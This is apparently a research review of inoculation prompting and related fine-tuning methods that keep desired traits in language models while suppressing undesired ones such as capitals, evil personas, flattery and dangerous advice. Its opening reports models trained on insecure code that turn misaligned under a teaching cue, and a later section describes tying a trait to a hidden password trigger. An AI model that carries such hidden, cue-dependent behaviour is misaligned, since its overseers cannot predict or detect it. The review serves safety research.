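Tan and colleagues have clearer evidence that training itself can create a cue for misalignment. They tested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, a context that works much like an inoculation prompt. The models showed no misalignment under the default prompt but a little under "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", where the original model showed none. The trained models had therefore learned a harmful behaviour and tied it to the educational context, so having less to learn does not fully explain the result.

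### When the separation is selective

Some of the disagreement about Spanish and capitalization disappears when the test prompts match. The experiments on conditionalization tested Qwen models under "You are a helpful assistant" and found that inoculating against Spanish also reduced the use of capitals. Under the same prompt, Tan and colleagues' inoculated Qwen wrote in English capitals only 35% of the time. Its better result came from adding "Be concise". The results may therefore be fairly close for capitalization.

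The two sets of experiments conflict over Spanish. Tan and colleagues' Qwen model used Spanish in every reply after inoculation against capitals, whereas a fixed prompt reduced Spanish in the conditionalization experiments. The training answers came from different models, and the conditionalization experiments used only one run per condition. Either could contribute to the difference, but nobody has tested them separately.

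For the pairs built from prompted answers, the amount of training is a good candidate for explaining why the results differ. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on about 1,700 examples and found that nearly everything carried over to the neutral prompt. The experiments that found strong suppression trained Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 examples, and suppression increased with the size of the dataset. Both teams used training and test prompts that differed by as little as one word, so a larger difference between prompts can't be the main reason. The model may matter too, but its effect can't be separated from that of the number of examples because the experiments differed in both.

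The available results suggest that inoculation is most selective when the instruction strongly produces the undesired trait and doesn't affect the desired one, as with brevity and playfulness. The desired trait must also persist once the instruction is removed, which is more likely when training uses several wordings of the instruction and computes the loss only on the answers. But more wordings weaken the protection against the undesired trait, so the best number depends on the purpose. A developer removing a harmless style might accept some leakage to keep the desired trait. If the undesired trait is dangerous advice, it makes more sense to give up some of the desired trait for stronger protection.

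The developer can check how the instruction affects both traits before training by giving it to the original model. The value of $k$ is harder to predict. Measuring it requires a trained model and scores for the desired trait with and without the instruction, so it makes sense to try the method on a small part of the data first. A good result on a small sample may not hold with more training, though, because conditionalization can grow as training continues.

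## Separating traits with cleaner examples or changes to the training run

Selective inoculation adds the inoculation prompt only to training examples that show the undesired trait. The other examples keep the model's usual system prompt, so the model also sees the desired trait without the added instruction. Tan and colleagues did this with their Spanish and French mixture. In April 2026, researchers tried it on the all-caps answers, where every example shows the desired trait, capital letters, and half are also evil, hallucinated or flattering.

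For the evil pair, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the harmful half of the examples with the prompt "You are a malicious evil assistant" and on the harmless half with its default prompt. It kept more of the capitals trait than when every example had the malicious prompt, and the evil trait fell about as much. The hallucination and flattery pairs showed the same pattern, although hallucination responded least to either kind of inoculation. Both versions were equally good at limiting the spread from evil answers to hallucination and flattery. When the desired trait was citing sources instead of writing in capitals, the two versions gave almost the same results.

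These tests were small, with one training run per condition and 20 questions per trait. They also lack the obvious baseline of deleting the harmful half and training only on the harmless answers in capitals. Selective inoculation could therefore be better than inoculating everything but no better than filtering the data.

Some of the suppression also came from conditionalization. Training with a fact about bananas instead of the malicious prompt also reduced the evil trait when the test used Qwen's default prompt. The banana fact had a weaker effect when the test prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The malicious prompt still worked there, but it also made the model write in capitals somewhat less.

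A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the data can't write the inoculation prompt, so the researchers tried two ways to generate one. In the first, they asked a language model to flag suspicious examples and write a prompt from them. The second used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The researchers looked for features that were more active on the training answers than on the model's own answers to the same questions, and discarded those that capitals or ordinary helpfulness would explain. A language model then wrote a prompt from descriptions of the remaining features. The resulting prompts suppressed the trait shown in the data about as well as the hand-written one, but in some cases they didn't stop the spread to other harmful traits.

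### Stratified inoculation on French in capitals

When nearly every example shows both traits, few are clean, meaning they show only the desired trait. Stratified inoculation prompting repeats the clean examples and spreads them over many different prompts. In their August 2026 version of the method, Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 positions, counting each appearance of an example as one position. Of these, 3,750 were French answers in capitals, always under the inoculation prompt. The other 1,250 were French answers with ordinary capitalization, split equally among four kinds of control prompt. They came from only 250 distinct answers, so each answer appeared about five times.

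| Kind of prompt | Example | What the paired answers teach |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | "You write every response in ALL CAPS" | Capitals belong with this request |
| Neutral | "Please act as a supportive assistant" | French is the normal behaviour, and capitals are not |
| Unrelated statement | "Snow leopards are native to the mountain ranges of Central and South Asia" | An odd system prompt is not a cue for capitals |
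| Opposite request | "Compose every reply using lowercase letters only" | A prompt about typography is not enough to bring out capitals |
| Direct negation | An order to reject the instruction below, followed by the inoculation prompt | Even the exact words are not enough if the prompt forbids them |

The opposite request, to use only lower case, has a small flaw. The clean answers start their sentences with capital letters, so training on them teaches the model to ignore part of the instruction.

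The style part of the loss shows why this arrangement should work. Let $r$ be the probability of capitals under the inoculation prompt and $q$ the probability under the control prompts. Then

$$L = -0.75 \ln r - 0.25 \ln (1-q)$$

A model that ignores the system prompt has $q = r$. Its lowest possible loss is 0.56 nats, which it reaches by using capitals 75% of the time. A model that uses capitals only under the inoculation prompt can bring the loss to zero, so training now favours the distinction the developer wants. Under uniform inoculation, the loss has no term for any other prompt, so it doesn't constrain the model's behaviour there.

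We can use the same formula to estimate how much repetition is useful. If each of the 250 clean answers appeared once, they would fill 5% of the positions, and ignoring the prompt would add only 0.20 nats to the loss. Repeating them until they fill 25% nearly triples that increase, but repeating them until they fill 50% raises it only to 0.69 nats.

### Leakage and retention in the two style pairs

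The August tests ran each model under 16 system-prompt conditions. Three request the undesired trait, either with the inoculation prompt or with a paraphrase. The other 13 are used for the leakage score and fall into six families: no system prompt, irrelevant prompts, negations, and prompts that share the inoculation prompt's structure, keywords or subject. Dymkiewicz and colleagues published the full paper in September. It uses one fewer condition for most pairs and gives separate scores for each.

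The table covers the two pairs in which the undesired trait is a style. All scores run from 0 to 100, and each is an average over three training runs, except the scores for the original models. Scores outside the leakage columns come from tests with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

| Training | French | Capitals | Leakage of capitals | Confidence statements | Poetic style | Leakage of poetic style |
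|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 4.9 | – | 5.0 | 7.1 | – |
| Ordinary, 5% clean | 32.0 | 83.0 | – | 83.4 | 67.4 | – |
| Uniform inoculation, 5% clean | 52.9 | 11.5 | 31.1 | 67.9 | 16.4 | 21.0 |
| Stratified inoculation | 71.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 81.0 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| 250 clean answers, repeated | 69.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 82.4 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 5,000 clean answers | 67.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 85.0 | 19.6 | 17.1 |

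Stratified inoculation did better than uniform inoculation on every measure for both pairs. The clearest gain was in leakage of capitals, which fell from 31.1 to 5.2. Mean leakage across all six pairs in the paper fell from 52.9 to 22.4, so capitals were an unusually easy case.

The August post reports that, averaged over five pairs, leakage with stratified inoculation was as low as in a model trained entirely on clean answers. The September paper adds a sixth pair, on medical advice, and its results no longer support this. Mean leakage was 11.5 with stratified inoculation and 5.2 with clean answers only, on the normalized scale described earlier, here out of 100. Stratified inoculation retained 97% as much of the desired trait as clean answers did.

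Ordinary fine-tuning produced a surprisingly low French score of 32.0, although every training answer was in French. The judge's rubric requires coherent, grammatical French, and a small model may write worse French in capitals, or it may have written English in capitals. Either way, suppressing the capitals raised the French score, so the two traits were competing.

The result in the row for 250 repeated answers weakens the case for stratified inoculation. The researchers dropped all the answers in capitals, or all those in poetic prose, and showed the model each clean answer about 20 times. This worked as well as stratified inoculation on both style pairs, with less leakage. The thousands of answers with both traits apparently contributed little, which makes sense if Qwen already writes good French and only needs to learn to do so by default.

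Repetition alone did worse than stratified inoculation on content traits. When historical context was the desired trait and dangerous advice about extreme sports was the undesired one, it scored 66.2 on historical context, compared with 83.0 for stratified inoculation. For the financial advice pair, the validity check rejected 287 of 600 replies as too garbled or doubtful to score, compared with only 23 for French and 4 for the confidence pair.

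Stratified inoculation also scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, by 13 points for the French pair and 20 for the poetic pair. Some of this difference may be due to style, because the test counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't find the chosen option in it.

### Varied prompts and repeated examples

To see what the control prompts contribute, Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models without any repetition. For French, putting the clean answers under a single neutral prompt barely reduced the leakage of capitals, from 31.4 to 28.9, while using all four kinds of prompt cut it to 9.8. French improved about equally in both cases, from 52.9 to around 65. One neutral prompt is therefore enough to keep the desired trait, but the model needs a variety of prompts to learn that capitals don't belong under other prompts.

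The results were different for the poetic pair. A single neutral prompt restored the confidence statements but raised the leakage of poetic style from 19.8 to 29.8, and the four kinds of prompt gave 24.4. Uniform inoculation had probably been suppressing both traits by associating them with its prompt, and the clean examples weakened those associations. Stratified inoculation leaked less than uniform inoculation on this pair only with repetition.

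Repetition helped most when clean answers were scarcest. With 50 distinct answers, repeating them until they filled half the positions lowered mean leakage by 25 points on the normalized scale, compared with using each once. With 250, filling half the positions lowered it by 13 points, and filling a quarter lowered it slightly more. Using the 250 answers about five times each even produced slightly less leakage (1.8 points) than using 1,250 distinct answers once. This is useful because developers can repeat answers for free.

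The clean answers do have to show the desired trait. In another experiment on the French pair, 90% of the training answers were French in capitals and the rest were ordinary answers with neither trait. The model's French score stayed at about 2, the same as before training. When the remaining 10% were in French without capitals, the score rose to 69. It still reached 64 when they were French solutions to maths problems. If both traits are missing whenever the inoculation prompt is, the model evidently learns to make both depend on that prompt.

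### Sorting errors

A filter that picks out clean examples can wrongly accept answers with the undesired trait or wrongly reject clean ones, and the first mistake is much more harmful. Dymkiewicz and colleagues simulated both by swapping answers between the groups. When they replaced a dozen of the 250 clean answers with versions that had the trait, mean leakage rose from 22.4 to 29.7, even though those dozen answers, with repetition, filled only 60 of the 5,000 training positions. When they instead put clean answers in about 1,875 of the positions under the inoculation prompt, leakage fell slightly, to 20.1.

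This follows from the loss, because an answer in capitals under a neutral prompt directly teaches the model to write in capitals under neutral prompts. A clean answer under the inoculation prompt only makes capitals less certain under that prompt, which the leakage measure excludes. For French, when half the supposedly clean answers were in capitals, leakage rose by 41 points to about 46, roughly as expected if the model copies the proportions in its data. The same error raised the leakage of poetic style by 32 points.

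A developer should therefore inoculate when unsure whether an answer shows the trait. Capitals are seldom hard to judge, but a judge of poetry is likely to miss the same kind of mildly poetic answer every time. The simulated errors were random, so they don't show how harmful these repeated misses would be.

### Matched data, supervised training and a trait that remains

Dymkiewicz and colleagues created versions of every answer with and without the undesired trait. They used a language model to add the traits to existing answers, then removed the undesired one. Real data may contain several unwanted traits at once, in varying strengths. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and later reinforcement learning might blur the boundary the model has learned or reward the undesired trait again.

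The model can also still show the trait when prompted for it. If the trait is dangerous advice, one might reduce this by deliberately including some clean answers in the training examples that use the inoculation prompt. When half of those answers were clean, the undesired trait appeared under the prompt about half as often, averaged over the six pairs.

A stricter version adds a password. The examples with both traits include the inoculation prompt and the words "only when dziew is present", while some clean examples include the same prompt with a wrong password or none. A company could then strip the password from users' messages. In the French pair, the capitals score was 87.2 when the inoculation prompt included the correct password and 6.6 when it had no password. The restriction was weaker for poetic style, which scored 29.9 when the password appeared with a helpful-assistant prompt.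 Requiring a password for a style seems like a mistake, though, because a user who asks for capitals should get them.

### Rewriting every answer

The row for 5,000 clean answers in the results table in effect tests rewriting. GPT-5.4-mini restored normal capitalization in the French answers, which a simple program can't fully do because it can't identify which words are names. It also turned the poetic answers into prose and was told to keep the claims, the examples and their order. LLM judges then checked each pair for both traits, for coherence and for faithfulness to the original, and the researchers discarded pairs that failed. A developer with a fixed dataset would have to retry those rewrites or lose the examples.

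After training on rewritten French, the model scored 4.6 for capitals, about the same as its 4.9 before training. Rewriting worked less well for the poetic pair, where the poetic score rose from 7.1 to 19.6. The checks accepted prose versions with a poetic score of up to 30, so some verse may have survived. In one published answer, five and six meet in a "copper-bright clasp" to make 30. The prose version is "5 and 6 multiply to 30", which someone writing from scratch would be unlikely to say. Leftover verse can't be the whole explanation, however, because training on 250 of the same prose versions, repeated, gave a score of only 9.4.

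Rewriting takes at least one model call per answer, plus several for the judges. For the medical pair, the rewriting model could change doses, thresholds and timing where safety required it, so the data's quality depended on that model's medical knowledge.

Rewriting also combines well with stratified inoculation, whose clean answers were themselves rewrites. If every answer in a dataset shows both traits, a developer could rewrite 250 of them, check those carefully and inoculate the rest. This would take about a twentieth of the work of rewriting the whole dataset.

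### Inoculation adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning can adjust while the original weights stay fixed. *Inoculation Adapters* uses one to supply the undesired trait during training, in place of a prompt or a steering vector. The output of an adapted layer during training is

$$Wx + B_u A_u x + B_t A_t x$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ holds the original weights, and each pair $B$, $A$ is an adapter. The experimenters first train the adapter marked $u$ on examples that show only the undesired trait. They then freeze it and train the task adapter, marked $t$, on the data with both traits. Since the model already writes in capitals, say, there is little pressure on the task adapter to learn them. Afterwards the experimenters delete the $u$ term, and the capitals should go with it.

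The method needs a separate set of examples that show only the undesired trait, but it doesn't need an inoculation prompt or sorting. The examples can be on any topic. For the pair of French and capitals, the experimenters used 5,000 answers in capitals to questions from a different source. Across six pairs, matching the questions to the training data brought no clear improvement. The examples do have to show the undesired trait itself, because an adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped much less, and one with random weights had no effect.

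In one of the nine pairs, an inoculation adapter worked where an inoculation prompt failed. The training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the next by 8, and so on, so "chat" becomes "jpjd". The cipher is a kind of style trait, since anyone with the key can remove it without changing the meaning. The prompt failed because Llama-3.1-70B couldn't write in the cipher on request. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in readable French without reliably learning the cipher, although no training answer contained a word of ordinary French.

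The experimenters also paired capitals, as the undesired trait, with French, and poetic style with confidence statements. For French and capitals, prompts that resembled an inoculation prompt brought the capitals back after ordinary inoculation, but not after training with the basic adapter. Averaged over all nine pairs, the basic adapter suppressed the undesired trait strongly but kept less of the desired one than inoculation prompting did. A version that learns how strongly to apply the frozen adapter at each token kept more of the desired trait, but some weak leaks of capitals returned. The averages have wide margins of error, so the ranking of the methods could change with other pairs.

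### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Preventative steering adds the undesired trait to the activations during training, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning takes it out. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one that represent the trait, the method replaces each activation $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - V V^{\top} h$$

If a trait lies along the first axis of a two-dimensional space, projecting it out changes an activation of (3, 4) to (0, 4). The projection also removes the training signal along the trait's directions, so fine-tuning can't use them to strengthen the trait. The developer stops applying the projection when training ends.

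*Inoculation Adapters* uses this method as a baseline on all nine pairs, including both style pairs. On average, it combined suppression and retention less well than the adapters did. A penalty for departing from the original model on neutral prompts, which is related to persona-preserving regularization, did worst overall, presumably because it also stops the desired trait from spreading.

Ablation may not work well for a trait like writing in capitals. The training answers are still in capitals, so the loss still pushes the model to produce them. With the usual directions blocked, the model may learn another way to produce capitals, which would remain after training. Measuring capitals with and without the projection during training would show whether this happens.

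| Method | What the developer needs | Main extra cost | Tests involving style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective inoculation | A prompt for the undesired trait and a label for each example | Sorting the data | Capitals to keep, with three content traits to suppress |
| Stratified inoculation | A prompt and a small set of reliably clean examples | Strict sorting, or a few hundred rewrites | French with capitals; confidence with poetic style |
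| Rewriting every answer | A description of the trait that an editor can follow | Several model calls per answer | French with capitals; confidence with poetic style |
| Inoculation adapter | Separate examples of the undesired trait alone | Making those examples and training a second adapter | French with capitals; confidence with poetic style; French in cipher |
| Concept ablation | Directions in the activations that represent the trait | Finding the directions | The same pairs as the adapter, as a baseline |

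Nobody has run all five methods on one style pair under the same conditions. The stratified and adapter experiments on French with capitals had similar conditions, with the same model, source of questions and inoculation prompt. But the adapter experiment used less than a third of the learning rate, which probably left weaker traits to separate. A fair comparison should also include training on 250 clean answers alone, because it was the simplest approach for these two style pairs and no other method clearly beat it.
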